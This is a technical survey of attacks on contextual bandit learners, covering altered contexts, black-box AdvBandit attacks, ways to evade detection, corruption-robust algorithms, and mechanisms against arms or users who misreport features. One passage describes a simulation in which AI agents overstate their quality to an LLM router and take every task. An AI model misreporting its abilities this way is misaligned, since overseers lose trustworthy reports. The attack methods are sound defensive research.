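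This explanation doesn't account for the results on Jester and MovieLens, where Thompson sampling also makes random draws. The number of target arms may matter. The synthetic data had only 3, while Jester had 12 and MovieLens had more than 1,000, so a few targets with clean records may have been easier to find on those two datasets. The paper doesn't test this.

Randomisation is therefore not a dependable defence, although the paper calls both randomised algorithms more robust than LinUCB. For ε-greedy, the table supports that claim only on the synthetic data. One reason occasional random plays don't help is that least squares gives large features more influence. In the example, a record with a feature of 1 counts 25 times as much in the denominator of the estimate as one with a feature of 0.2. The learner would need more than 15 clean records of the non-target arm for every altered one to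 rank the two arms correctly again.

Even on the synthetic data, where Thompson sampling was resistant to the attacker's choice of arm, its regret grew linearly, as it did for every attacked algorithm on every dataset. To attack Thompson sampling on that data, though, the attacker had to keep altering contexts, and the total size of the alterations also grew linearly.

### Altering one user's context

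An attacker would struggle to intercept every visitor's data, since websites usually protect these channels with authentication and encryption. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also consider an attacker who controls a single user's device, for example through malware, and can change the browsing history that the learner receives. This attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the learner choose a target arm on the current visit. Unlike the enlargement attack, this one works by misleading the learner in its current choice.

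Sometimes no change to the context will make the target arm look best. Suppose the learner knows the weights exactly, and three non-target arms have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A target arm with weights (0.4, 0.4) lies inside the triangle these points form, so its weights are a weighted average of the other three. Its reward in any context is then the same weighted average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of the three.

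A target with weights (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle, and in the context (1, 1) it earns 1.2 while the others earn at most 1. If the user's true context is (1, 0.2), the first arm is best, with a reward of 1 against 0.72 for the target. An attacker can make the target appear best by moving the context a distance of slightly more than 0.39, and the learner then loses 0.28 in reward on that visit.

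The weights are unknown, so LinUCB keeps a confidence set for each arm containing all the weights that remain plausible. The attack is possible exactly when some point in a target arm's confidence set lies outside the convex hull of the non-target arms' sets, the smallest convex region containing them all. This condition assumes that the attacker can use any altered context, including a vector that is too long or that no real user could have.

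In the experiment, one of 100 equally common contexts belonged to the infected user, and the target was the worst arm for that user. The full search for a suitable change is slow, so Garcelon and colleagues also tried a simplified version that uses only the target's estimated weights and ignores the rest of its confidence set. The table shows how often the attack made the algorithm choose the target arm, averaged over 40 runs.

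| Learner | Search | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | none | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB | simplified | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinUCB | full | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| ε-greedy | none | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| ε-greedy | full | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Thompson sampling | none | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Thompson sampling | simplified | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |

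Only 5% of the arms in Jester have weights inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% in MovieLens and 20% in the synthetic data, which helps to explain why the simplified search did so well on Jester. Garcelon and colleagues attacked Thompson sampling only with a simplified search, which may make it look safer than LinUCB. Compared with the simplified search on LinUCB, this attack did slightly worse on two datasets and better on one.

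The attacker has to alter the context on every visit, so the total size of the alterations grows linearly. The total harm to the system depends on how often the infected user appears. If that user makes 1% of all visits and loses 0.28 each time, regret grows by 2,800 over a million rounds.

### Attacking without access to the learner

The attacks described so far require detailed knowledge of the learner. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the true contexts and the learner's chosen arms, not the rewards or the learner's internal estimates. The attack, AdvBandit, builds a model of the learner from its past choices and uses it to decide when and how to alter the context. A separate bandit algorithm balances the effect of each alteration against the risk of detection.

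AdvBandit was tested on five learners. NeuralUCB, Neural-LinUCB and NeuralTS use neural networks to predict rewards, and NeuralTS chooses arms by Thompson sampling. R-NeuralUCB and RobustBandit, the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, are meant to withstand corruption. In each of 5,000 rounds, the learner had to find the one item out of ten that gave a reward of 1. In the three datasets, that item was a poorly rated restaurant (Yelp), a poorly rated film (MovieLens) or a fake news article (Disin). The attacker altered the context in at most 200 rounds, or 4%.

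Regret was 616 on Yelp, 683 on MovieLens and 573 on Disin. An attack based on *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (2018) produced regret of 211, 226 and 191. If each wrong choice adds 1 to regret, a regret of 616 means that the learner still chose correctly in about 88% of rounds. The 200 altered rounds can directly add at most 200, so the rest must come from the other 4,800. Some of it would accumulate without an attack, as the learner tries different choices. In a separate test on Yelp, random alterations led to a regret of only 134, which suggests that much of the remainder arises because false records have damaged the learner's model.

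The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For AdvBandit's attack on R-NeuralUCB on Yelp with 200 altered rounds, the paper reports a regret of 673 in several tables, 573 in another and 393 in yet another. In the table with 393, the best rival attack reached 231, so AdvBandit caused 1.7 times as much regret, compared with three times in the main comparison.

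Randomised choices again helped only somewhat. On Yelp, the attack misled NeuralTS in 66.0% of altered rounds, compared with 78.8% for NeuralUCB and 76.6% for Neural-LinUCB. The two robust algorithms had lower rates, at 58.2% for RobustBandit and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB. The paper gives different rates for some of these learners elsewhere.

Telikani and Gandomi also state a lower bound on the learner's regret, but a central step in their proof is backwards. They claim that an attack succeeds when the gap between the best arm and the target is large compared with the effect of the alteration. Suppose the gap is 0.5 and the alteration can change each arm's predicted reward by at most 0.1. The best arm still leads by at least 0.3, so a learner with accurate predictions would choose it, but they count this 0.3 as a margin in the attacker's favour. The attack may still work, because a neural network's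 predictions can change more sharply than the true rewards do, but the evidence for this is experimental.

### What gives an altered context away

The simplest sign of an attack is a context outside the permitted range. Ding and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will keep the length of every context at or below 1. Garcelon and colleagues note that a context longer than L would be easy to detect.

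An enlarged context can stand out even if it stays within the range. The theorem requires true contexts to be short so that the attacker has room to enlarge them, but this makes the enlarged ones unusual. In the example with one feature, the learner receives a 1 after receiving only 0.2 in earlier rounds. A constant feature would also expose the attack, because multiplying the whole context by 5 would turn a 1 into a 5. The attacker could leave that feature alone and enlarge the others, but LinUCB might then change its choice in the altered round, and the proof would no longer apply.

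More generally, the learner can compare the distribution of recent contexts with that of trusted records. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that a careful attacker can pass this test. In its example, the first of two states occurs a third of the time and the second two-thirds. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reverses these frequencies, which is easy to notice. An attacker who always misreports the first state but misreports the second only half the time leaves the frequencies unchanged. This attack lowers the learner's expected reward from 1 to 1/6, while always misreporting both states lowers it to 0.

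Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the learner can't use rewards to detect the attack. But a bandit observes its rewards, and in this example it would quickly notice the problem. Whenever it sees the first state, the true state is the second, so the action that should earn a reward never does.

Comparing rewards with predictions works best if the learner already has a reliable model. In the enlargement example, a learner that knew the non-target arm's true weight would predict a reward of 4 × 1 = 4, although no reward can exceed 1, and would receive 0.8. But if the attack starts in the first round, all the learner's records of this arm are altered. It then estimates a weight of 0.8 and predicts a reward of 0.8, which matches the reward it receives. A random play of the arm in an unaltered round would reveal a mismatch, because the learner would predict 0.16 and receive 0.8. Random exploration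 can therefore help detect this attack even when it doesn't prevent the harm.

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* considers an attacker who changes stored records to control the choice in one context. The change often affects choices in other contexts too, which makes the attack harder to hide. A defender could check whether the learner's choices have changed for users the attacker had no reason to target.

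An attacker can also avoid notice by altering few rounds. On Yelp, when AdvBandit altered about 200 of 5,000 rounds, regret was 673 and the detection rate was 0.19. Altering all 5,000 rounds raised regret only to 721 but raised the detection rate to 0.42. Averages are especially poor at revealing rare alterations. Suppose an alteration lowers the reward in a given context from 0.8 to 0.4, and rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker alters every round, the drop in average reward exceeds two standard errors after about 6 rounds. If the attacker alters 4% of rounds, the average falls by only 0.016, and the drop takes about 3,900 rounds to exceed two standard errors.

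## How can a learner limit the influence of contexts it cannot trust?

A learner often can't tell which contexts an attacker has altered, but it can limit the damage if the alterations are small in total. It can widen its confidence intervals to cover the worst effect the alterations could have had, or give less weight to the records that could mislead it most. Most of the theory concerns corrupted rewards, and only part of it carries over to altered contexts.

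### Treating a false context as a reward error

When the learner files a genuine reward under a false context x̃, the reward equals

r = θᵀx̃ + θᵀ(x − x̃) + η

Reporting the context as x̃ when it is really x produces the same record as a correct context x̃ with θᵀ(x − x̃) added to the reward. Suppose a single feature has a weight of 0.5, a true value of 0.8 and a reported value of 0.2. The expected reward is 0.4, but it would be 0.1 if the true value were 0.2, so the record looks like one with a correct context and a reward that is 0.3 too high.

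With random measurement error, this added term misleads least squares. A defence based on a corruption budget needs only a limit on the error's size. If the weights have length at most 1, the error is at most ‖x − x̃‖ in each round, so the errors sum to at most C over all rounds. This bound holds whether an attacker, a faulty sensor or a user's brother caused the errors.

Ding and colleagues use this to work out the effect on ridge regression. With V = λI + Σ x̃x̃ᵀ, the estimate differs from the true weights by

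θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ Σ x̃η + V⁻¹ Σ x̃ θᵀ(x − x̃) − λV⁻¹θ

The first term comes from reward noise, the second from false contexts and the third from the ridge penalty. The usual multiplier β covers the first and third. Adding a bound on the second, Ding and colleagues show that with high probability the predicted reward for any feature vector z is within

(β + γC) √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

of its true expected reward. If λ is at least 1, γ is at most about √(2d log(1 + T/(dλ))), or roughly 15 with ten features and a million rounds.

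False features also distort the learner's choice of arm. In any round, the resulting loss is at most the error in the best arm's features plus the error in the chosen arm's features, so it adds at most C to regret over all rounds.

Ding and colleagues allow an attacker who knows the reward noise in advance, but their proof holds only if the noise averages zero given the altered features. An attacker who knows the noise might steer the learner to one arm when the noise is positive and to another when it is negative, which would bias the reward records for both arms.

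### Widening the confidence intervals

A learner that knows C can run LinUCB with the larger multiplier β + γC. The usual argument for optimistic algorithms then gives regret of order

d(C + 1)√T

With a million rounds, ten features and C = 100, the regret bound is about 1.01 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed a million anyway, and the bound is uninformative at these values.

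The factor γ is part of the problem. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler bound that makes it unnecessary. When features have length at most 1, x̃ᵀV⁻¹x̃ is at most 1/λ, so increasing the multiplier by C/√λ is enough. With λ = 1, regret is then of order d√T + C√(dT), or about 326,000 in the example.

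The widened intervals still shrink too slowly. Suppose the features only mark which arm the learner played. After n plays of an arm, errors with a total size of 100 can shift its average reward by at most 100/n, which is 0.1 after 1,000 plays. But the extra width shrinks like 100/√n, so it takes a million plays to fall to 0.1. The learner therefore keeps trying inferior arms long after the errors have stopped having much effect on the average rewards.

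### RobustBandit: learning the budget

A learner rarely knows the attacker's budget C, so Ding and colleagues' RobustBandit tries the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to at least 2KT, where K is the number of arms. It divides the run into epochs of about d√T rounds. At the start of each epoch, EXP3, an algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary may control, picks one of the candidate budgets. LinUCB then restarts without any old data and uses the width for that candidate. After the epoch, EXP3 uses the total reward to update the probability of picking that candidate.

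Restarting removes the effect of earlier false records on the estimates, but it also discards all the genuine ones. The regret bound is of order

√d (C + 1) T^(3/4) + d^(3/2) C T^(1/4)

The first term is large because the learner must use wide intervals in every epoch, even if the attacker uses the whole budget in one. In the example with a million rounds, ten features and C = 100, the first term is about 10 million, ten times the largest possible regret. For it to fall below T, C would have to be less than about 9, or, with C still at 100, the run would have to last more than 10 billion rounds.

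The constants weaken the bound further. With 20 arms, there are 28 candidates and only 100 epochs of 10,000 rounds each, so EXP3 can try each candidate fewer than four times on average. Even without an attack, the bound's term for learning which candidate to use is about 2.5 million.

Ding and colleagues also tested RobustBandit with these values of T, d, C and K, on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. It had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm. A variant that kept its old data and picked a new candidate in every round did much better than RobustBandit, but has no regret guarantee.

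These experiments are weak evidence about false contexts because both attacks that the paper describes alter rewards, although the caption to the results mentions attacks on context. One attack replaces the reward with noise around zero, and the other lowers it to just below that of the worst arm. The supplement describes no further experiments. The tests of AdvBandit did alter contexts, and that attack still misled RobustBandit in many of the altered rounds.

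### Giving less weight to unfamiliar features

He and colleagues take a different approach to corrupted rewards. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives each record the weight

w = min(1, α / √(xᵀV⁻¹x))

where x is the chosen arm's feature vector, α is a constant and V = λI + Σ wxxᵀ is the weighted tally of earlier records. The estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ wxr. A record has full weight if the learner has often seen similar features, and less weight if the features are unfamiliar.

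Suppose λ is 1 and the learner has 99 records in which the first feature was 1 and the second was 0. The tally is then 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Now consider two possible new records, each with a reward that is 0.5 too high:

| New record | √(xᵀV⁻¹x) | Weight if α = 0.1 | Error in the estimate, unweighted | Error in the estimate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature 1, second 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
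| First feature 0, second 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

Without weights, the same corruption does 50 times as much damage in the unfamiliar direction as in the familiar one. Weights reduce this ratio to about nine, but they also make the learner slower to use uncorrupted records. It needs about 180 records of the second feature, instead of 99, to raise that feature's tally to 100.

The weights depend only on the features, not on whether the reward looks plausible, so they don't identify corrupted records. A corrupted record with familiar features keeps its full weight, but it can do little harm because many other records are similar.

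With these weights, a reward error of size c adds at most αc to the multiplier that the confidence interval needs. All the errors together add at most αC. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of about 1, He and colleagues set α to roughly √d/C, so this addition is about √d, no larger in order than the multiplier β that the learner needs anyway. The weights fall below 1 mainly in early rounds, and the regret from those rounds is of order dC. Total regret is therefore of order

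d√T + dC

In the running example, this is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The constants and logarithms in the proof raise it to about 870,000 when the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. This is still far below the figure of about 46 million that a similar calculation gives for Ding and colleagues' wider intervals. For OFUL without any attack, a similar calculation gives about 480,000.

If C is unknown, the learner can set α using a guess. With a guess of √T, regret of order d√T is guaranteed only if C is at most √T. For a million rounds, this covers budgets up to 1,000. An attacker who alters contexts by 0.5 each round would exceed that budget after 2,000 rounds, or 0.2% of the run.

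He and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with five features and 20 arms, and reversed the sign of the expected reward in up to 450 rounds at the start. CW-OFUL had only slightly lower regret than OFUL and a greedy algorithm, and the regret of all three rose roughly linearly with the number of attacked rounds.

### What carries over to false contexts

He and colleagues consider only corrupted rewards. The extension to false contexts here is original and uses the same identity as before.

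If the learner runs CW-OFUL on the reported features, each false context acts as a reward error of at most ‖x − x̃‖, and together these errors add at most αC to the multiplier. The proof allows the available feature vectors to change in any way from round to round, so an attacker may choose them. Regret calculated from the reported features is therefore of order d√T + dC. Calculating it from the true features adds at most C, so the order stays the same. This suggests that uncertainty weighting is also a much better defence against false contexts than wider intervals, at least in theory.

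The argument requires rewards to be linear in the true features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The reward noise must average zero given the true features, the reported features and the chosen arm. The learner also needs an upper bound on C. The reported features must have bounded length, but the learner can enforce this by shortening any vector that is too long. Shortening never moves the reported vector further from the true one if the true one is within the limit.

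He et al. also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC, up to logarithmic factors, for problems in which every inferior arm is worse than the best by at least Δ. This bound doesn't carry over directly to corrupted contexts, because an attacker can alter the features so that two arms look almost equally good.

Their simulation can also be used to assess a context attack that reverses the sign of every feature. Because the simulated features are symmetric around zero, this attack would produce the same records as reversing the expected rewards. It would do the same damage to the model, but the learner would also lose reward by choosing among reversed features. The attack would be large by Ding and colleagues' measure, which counts the alterations to all arms. With 20 arms, it would use about 23 units of budget per round.

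In one respect, false contexts are easier to handle than corrupted rewards. A strong adversary sees which arm the learner played before deciding whether to corrupt the reward, while a weak adversary must commit to a corruption for every arm beforehand. A false context is set before the learner chooses, so the error it causes is of the weak kind. According to He and colleagues, combining CW-OFUL with COBE, a master algorithm from 2022, gives regret of order d√T + dC against a weak adversary without knowing C. If that guarantee also holds when an attacker chooses the feature vectors, it would cover false contexts and greatly improve on RobustBandit's T^(3/4).

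### Other bounds for corrupted rewards

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) presents one of the first defences for linear bandits. Its algorithm plays selected arms many times in each phase, averages the rewards and drops arms that look clearly worse. An attacker with a fixed budget has less influence on the averages as the phases get longer. The algorithm only works if the same feature vectors are available in every round, and an attacker who alters features can prevent that.

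The same paper shows that a greedy algorithm can withstand corrupted rewards without knowing C if the contexts are random and varied enough. An attacker who can alter the contexts could invalidate this guarantee too, by removing that variation.

In *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) allow changing feature vectors and an unknown budget. Their bound is smaller when the rewards have little noise, but it grows with C². With constant noise, it is of order C²d√T, which is useful only for very small budgets.

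Several papers from 2026 extend this work. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study rewards with occasional extreme values, whose variance may be infinite. Their algorithm uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small prediction errors but only in proportion to large ones. It also reduces the influence of records with unfamiliar features, much as CW-OFUL does. If the noise has finite moments up to order 1 + s, where s is between 0 and 1, regret is of order

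d T^(1/(1+s)) + d T^((1−s)/(2(1+s))) max(1, C)

When the variance is finite, s = 1 and the regret bound is d√T + dC for C of at least 1. With s = 0.4 and the running example's values, the first term rises from 10,000 to about 193,000 and the second from 1,000 to about 19,300, so extreme noise also increases the regret from corruption. The guarantee for an unknown C uses an upper bound on C, and regret grows with that upper bound, although according to the abstract the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of C.

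Tani and Futami assume that the learner sees the correct contexts. Since they allow the feature vectors to change freely, the argument for CW-OFUL should extend their result to false contexts under the same conditions.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) considers contexts that depend on earlier ones, where this dependence fades over time. The learner picks a set of weights and plays the arm that looks best under them. It then pairs the reward with the average features of the arms those weights would select across all contexts. When a weak adversary corrupts the rewards, regret is of order d√T + d^(3/2)C if the dependence fades quickly.

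This result doesn't cover false contexts, and the identity doesn't extend it to them. If two arms look almost equally good under the chosen weights, a tiny change in the features can make the learner switch between them. While those weights are still wrong, the arms' true rewards may differ greatly, so the reward error can be much larger than the change in the features.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study learners with limited resources, such as an advertising budget. An adversary can corrupt the rewards and the records of how much each action cost, but the contexts are correct. An expensive advert may then look cheap, so the learner spends its budget too quickly. In their review of earlier work on corruption, Wang and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues with allowing attacks on contexts and describe the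 later linear bounds as results about corrupted rewards.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies an adversary that can change the weights θ in every round and also corrupt the observed reward after seeing the chosen arm. Algorithms for changing weights usually divide a reward by the probability of playing that arm. If this probability is 0.01, a corruption of 1 shifts the estimate by 100, and an adversary that sees the chosen arm can corrupt only the rounds where this happens. Di and Gu therefore limit how far any single reward can move the estimates. Their regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, but the feature vectors must be fixed and known in advance, so the result doesn't cover false contexts.

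The table shows the bounds for a million rounds, ten features and C = 100, assuming rewards have finite variance. It omits constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

| Work | Is C known? | Regret | Value | False contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and colleagues | yes | √(dT) + d^(3/2)C | 6,300 | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | C²d√T | 100 million | not considered |
| Ding and colleagues, wider intervals | yes | d(C + 1)√T | 1.01 million | yes |
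| Ding and colleagues, RobustBandit | no | √d (C + 1)T^(3/4) | 10 million | yes |
| He and colleagues | yes | d√T + dC | 11,000 | by the extension above |
| Tani and Futami | yes | d√T + dC | 11,000 | by the same extension |
| Buyukkalayci and colleagues | no | d√T + d^(3/2)C | 13,000 | no |
| Di and Gu | yes | √(dT) + dC | 4,200 | no |

### What no learner can avoid

Some loss from false contexts is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows the true weights. Suppose there are two arms with features x and −x, the weight is 1, and x is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The attacker reports both features as 0 until its budget C runs out. Each altered round uses 0.4 of the budget, and the learner loses 0.2 on average because it can only guess. The expected loss is therefore C/2, so regret must grow at least in proportion to C in the worst case.

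For corrupted rewards, Bogunovic and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dC. An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose one of d arms has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and their features are unrelated. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes its reward to 0. The learner can't identify the good arm until it has played that arm more than C times. Since it doesn't know which arm to try, it may need about dC/2 rounds or more.

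This argument doesn't transfer directly to false contexts. Its adversary uses up its corruption budget only when the learner plays the good arm, whereas an attacker who alters contexts has to act before the learner chooses. The rewards are also uncorrupted when only contexts are false, so playing the good arm still earns 1. A gap therefore remains for false contexts between the lower bound of order C and the upper bound of order dC.

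If an algorithm that doesn't know C has regret of at most R without corruption, He and colleagues show that a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can cause linear regret on some problem. Suppose R is 10,000, with ten arms and a million rounds. One arm earns 1/4 and the others 1/8, so the bound on regret means that at least one inferior arm gets fewer than about 17,800 plays, with probability at least 1/2.

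Now suppose that this arm actually earns 3/8, but the adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it. The learner can't tell the two cases apart and loses at least 1/8 in nearly every round, or more than 120,000 in total. The adversary changes the rewards by a total of only about 4,400. An algorithm that explored more would be harder to fool, but it would have higher regret when there is no attack.

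This construction doesn't carry over directly to false contexts either, because the learner would receive the true reward of 3/8 and could notice that the arm is better than expected.

### When the errors never stop

A corruption budget is most useful when false contexts are rare. Suppose a sensor fails in 0.1% of a million rounds and each failure changes the features by 1. Then C is 1,000, and with ten features the bound d√T + dC is 20,000, or 0.02 per round. If the sensor fails in 10% of rounds, C is 100,000 and the bound exceeds a million, or more than 1 per round.

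With constant measurement noise, C grows in proportion to T. If there are ten features and the average error is 0.1 per round, dC equals T, so the bound guarantees nothing however long the learner runs. Widening the intervals is worse still, because even an arm played in every round would have an extra width of about 0.1T/√T = 0.1√T. This width grows with time, so the learner could never rule out an inferior arm.

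The weighting by He and colleagues also isn't the best choice when the reward error is at most ε in every round. Their bound then contains a term of order dεT, while other algorithms achieve √d εT, which is also linear in T.

Budgets give poor results here because they add up the sizes of the errors regardless of any pattern in them. Random errors of 0.1 and −0.1 count as 0.2, even though they may largely cancel out in the estimates. If the errors keep the same distribution, a model fitted to the observed features can approach the same-information benchmark, even when C is far too large for any of these defences to work.

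## What if the options being chosen report their own features falsely?

On many platforms, the learner gets an arm's features from someone who profits when it picks that arm, such as a seller describing their own product. Nothing limits how much they exaggerate, so defences based on a corruption budget don't help. The learner can instead set rules that make exaggeration unprofitable.

*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies arms that can misreport their features. The learner first announces its algorithm. In each round, every arm observes its own true features and reports a feature vector, which may be false. The learner then picks an arm and receives a reward that depends on that arm's true features. Each arm tries to maximize the number of times it is played, and the model has no built-in penalty for lying. The paper measures regret against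 the true-context benchmark.

### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose one seller offers running shoes and another offers hiking boots. Half the visitors are runners and half are hikers. A visitor clicks on the matching product with probability 0.8 and on the other with probability 0.4. Each seller reports a number between 0 and 1 for how well its product suits the visitor, and the learner shows the product with the higher number. Over 10,000 visits, the sellers can expect these results:

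| Reports | Visits for the shoe seller | Visits for the boot seller | Clicks per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| Shoe seller always reports 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both always report 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

If one seller exaggerates, the other must do the same or lose every visit. When both exaggerate, neither gets more visits than if both had reported honestly, and the learner loses 0.2 clicks per visit.

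This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no arm could get more plays by changing only its own reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a learner that uses the true weights and treats the reports as accurate has linear regret in every equilibrium, unless picking arms at random would already give sublinear regret. The same holds for LinUCB and RobustBandit, the defence by Ding and colleagues.

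Relying on exaggerated reports can even be worse than choosing at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) simulates a router that assigns 100 tasks among ten AI agents according to the quality each one claims. Three agents overstate their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 and receive every task. The work averages 0.55 in quality, compared with 0.68 under random assignment and 0.95 for a router that knows the true quality. The router never compares claims with results. Because results vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05, a single task would have exposed each false claim.

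### Removing arms that fall short of their claims

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their mechanisms on this comparison. If the learner knows the weights θ, it can turn each report x̃ into a promised reward θᵀx̃. Their Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism plays the arm that promises the most, and removes an arm permanently once

Σ θᵀx̃ > Σ r + 2√(n log T)

Both sums run over the n rounds in which the learner has played that arm. The last term allows for bad luck in the rewards. The name comes from game theory, where a grim trigger is a threat to end cooperation permanently after a betrayal.

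Suppose the shoe seller always reports 1 while the boot seller is honest. The shoe seller gets an average of 0.4 fewer clicks per visit than it promised, so the learner removes it after about 230 visits. By then the shoe seller has taken about 115 hikers from the boot seller, but it misses out on nearly 4,900 runners after its removal.

A more careful seller can exaggerate just enough to win some hikers while staying within the allowance. By the same calculation, it can take about 1,200 hikers in 10,000 visits, or 12%, and about 13,300 in a million visits, or 1.3%. The allowance grows only like √n, so lying gains a smaller share of visits as the number of visits grows.

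For this reason, truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium. If all other arms are honest, an arm can gain at most on the order of √T plays by lying, up to logarithmic factors. This result requires a fixed minimum gap between the best arm and the others. If the shoe seller needed to exaggerate by only 0.01 to win a hiker, the same allowance would cover many more visits, though the learner would lose less on each one.

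If all arms are honest, the learner has almost no regret, because it already knows the weights. In an exact equilibrium, arms may still use up the allowance, and some may go too far and be removed. With K arms, regret in every equilibrium is at most of order

K²√(KT)

With five arms and a million rounds, this is about 56,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm with sublinear regret can make complete honesty an exact equilibrium when rewards are noisy, because a single lie is too small to detect. They give a mechanism that achieves this when rewards are noiseless and the weights are known. It removes an arm at the first discrepancy and picks at random among the remaining arms in the last K + 1 rounds. An arm that lies can gain only one extra play, but it then loses more than one expected play in those final rounds.

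### When the weights are unknown

A learner that doesn't know θ can't calculate the promised rewards directly, and false reports also distort its estimate of θ. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism, or OptGTM, avoids having to learn the true weights. It fits a separate linear model to each arm's own reports and rewards, and plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. It removes an arm when

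Σ (θ̂ₐᵀx̃ − β√(x̃ᵀVₐ⁻¹x̃)) > Σ r + 2√(n log T)

The left side is a cautious version of what the arm's reports led the learner to expect. Here θ̂ₐ and Vₐ come from arm a's records alone.

Using a separate model for each seller already makes some lies pointless. If the shoe seller always reports 1, its model learns the seller's average reward, which is at most about 0.8. The seller then rarely beats an honest boot seller for hikers.

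An arm can still gain by reporting accurately at first and exaggerating later. Suppose a seller earns 0.4 per visit and reports 0.4 on five visits, so the learner estimates a weight of 1. The seller then reports 0.8 on five more visits but still earns 0.4 on each. Ignoring noise and the ridge penalty, the predictions the learner makes before each of these later visits add up to about 3.0, while the rewards add up to 2.0. If the learner instead refitted the model to all ten visits, the fitted values would total 3.6 and the rewards 4.0, so the comparison would no longer reveal the exaggeration. OptGTM therefore uses the predictions it made at the time.

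When all arms are honest, OptGTM has regret of order d√(KT), and an arm that lies while the others stay honest can gain at most the same order. Using a separate model for each arm raises regret by a factor of √K compared with ordinary linear bandits. In every exact equilibrium, regret is at most of order dK²√(KT). With five arms, five features and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 11,000 and 280,000, ignoring constants. The authors suspect that the factor K² is an artefact of the proof.

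In the experiments, five arms adjusted their reported features over 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds to get chosen more often. LinUCB did better than OptGTM while the arms were honest, but by the last epoch it did almost as badly as picking at random. OptGTM's regret stayed about the same throughout. The arms still misreported their features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on its choices.

The experiments don't show how much of this success is due to the threat of removal. Each arm kept the same false description for a whole epoch, so separate models alone could have corrected for much of the exaggeration. The paper does not test LinUCB with separate models and no removals.

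### Checking an arm against its rivals

*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each arm with a model fitted to the records of all the other arms, so an arm can't influence the standard it is judged by. This works only if all arms share the same reward function. If all arms report truthfully, COBRA's regret is of order d√T, without OptGTM's extra factor of √K.

The test is weak for an arm with unusual features, because other arms' records provide little information about it. Let M be the largest factor by which confidence widths grow when the learner leaves out one arm's records. If arms only overstate their value and the estimates meet a further condition, regret is at most of order Md√T + √(KT). When an arm has no similar rivals, M can grow like √T, which makes the bound linear in T. Verma and colleagues give an example in which a single arm gains a number of plays proportional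 to T by lying.

### When users hide their own context

The threat of removal does not deter someone who will never return. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies users who each appear once, report their own context and want the best expected reward for themselves. A patient in a clinical trial, for example, might misreport past side effects to avoid a less established treatment. The users' interests conflict with the learner's because exploration mainly benefits later users.

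In one example, five-sixths of users are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. Before seeing any data, the learner expects arm 1 to earn 1 from either type, and arm 2 to earn −1 from the common type and −0.5 from the rare type. By direct calculation, Thompson sampling plays arm 1 for 92% of common users and 83% of rare ones, so a rare user expects a reward of 0.74 by telling the truth and 0.88 by posing as a common user. The paper instead gives 76% and 62% for how often arm 1 is played, which create the same incentive for rare users to misreport their type.

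If rare users keep doing this, the learner can't find out that arm 2 is better for them. Hu and Duan prove that Thompson sampling can then have linear regret. A learner that ignores the reports when it explores avoids the problem, but its regret is of order T^(2/3). Pricing algorithms have a similar problem when buyers distort their features to get a lower price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a remedy in which the seller posts random prices while it explores, so buyers have no reason to lie.

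Hu and Duan's mechanism adjusts the Thompson sampling probabilities by solving a linear program in each round. The program finds the probabilities closest to the original ones, subject to two main constraints: no type can expect a higher reward by posing as another, and each arm's overall probability, averaged over the types, must stay the same. In the example, the only solution is to play arm 1 with probability 5/6 × 92% + 1/6 × 83%, or about 91%, for both types. Neither type then gains anything by lying, so the learner can get the true context.

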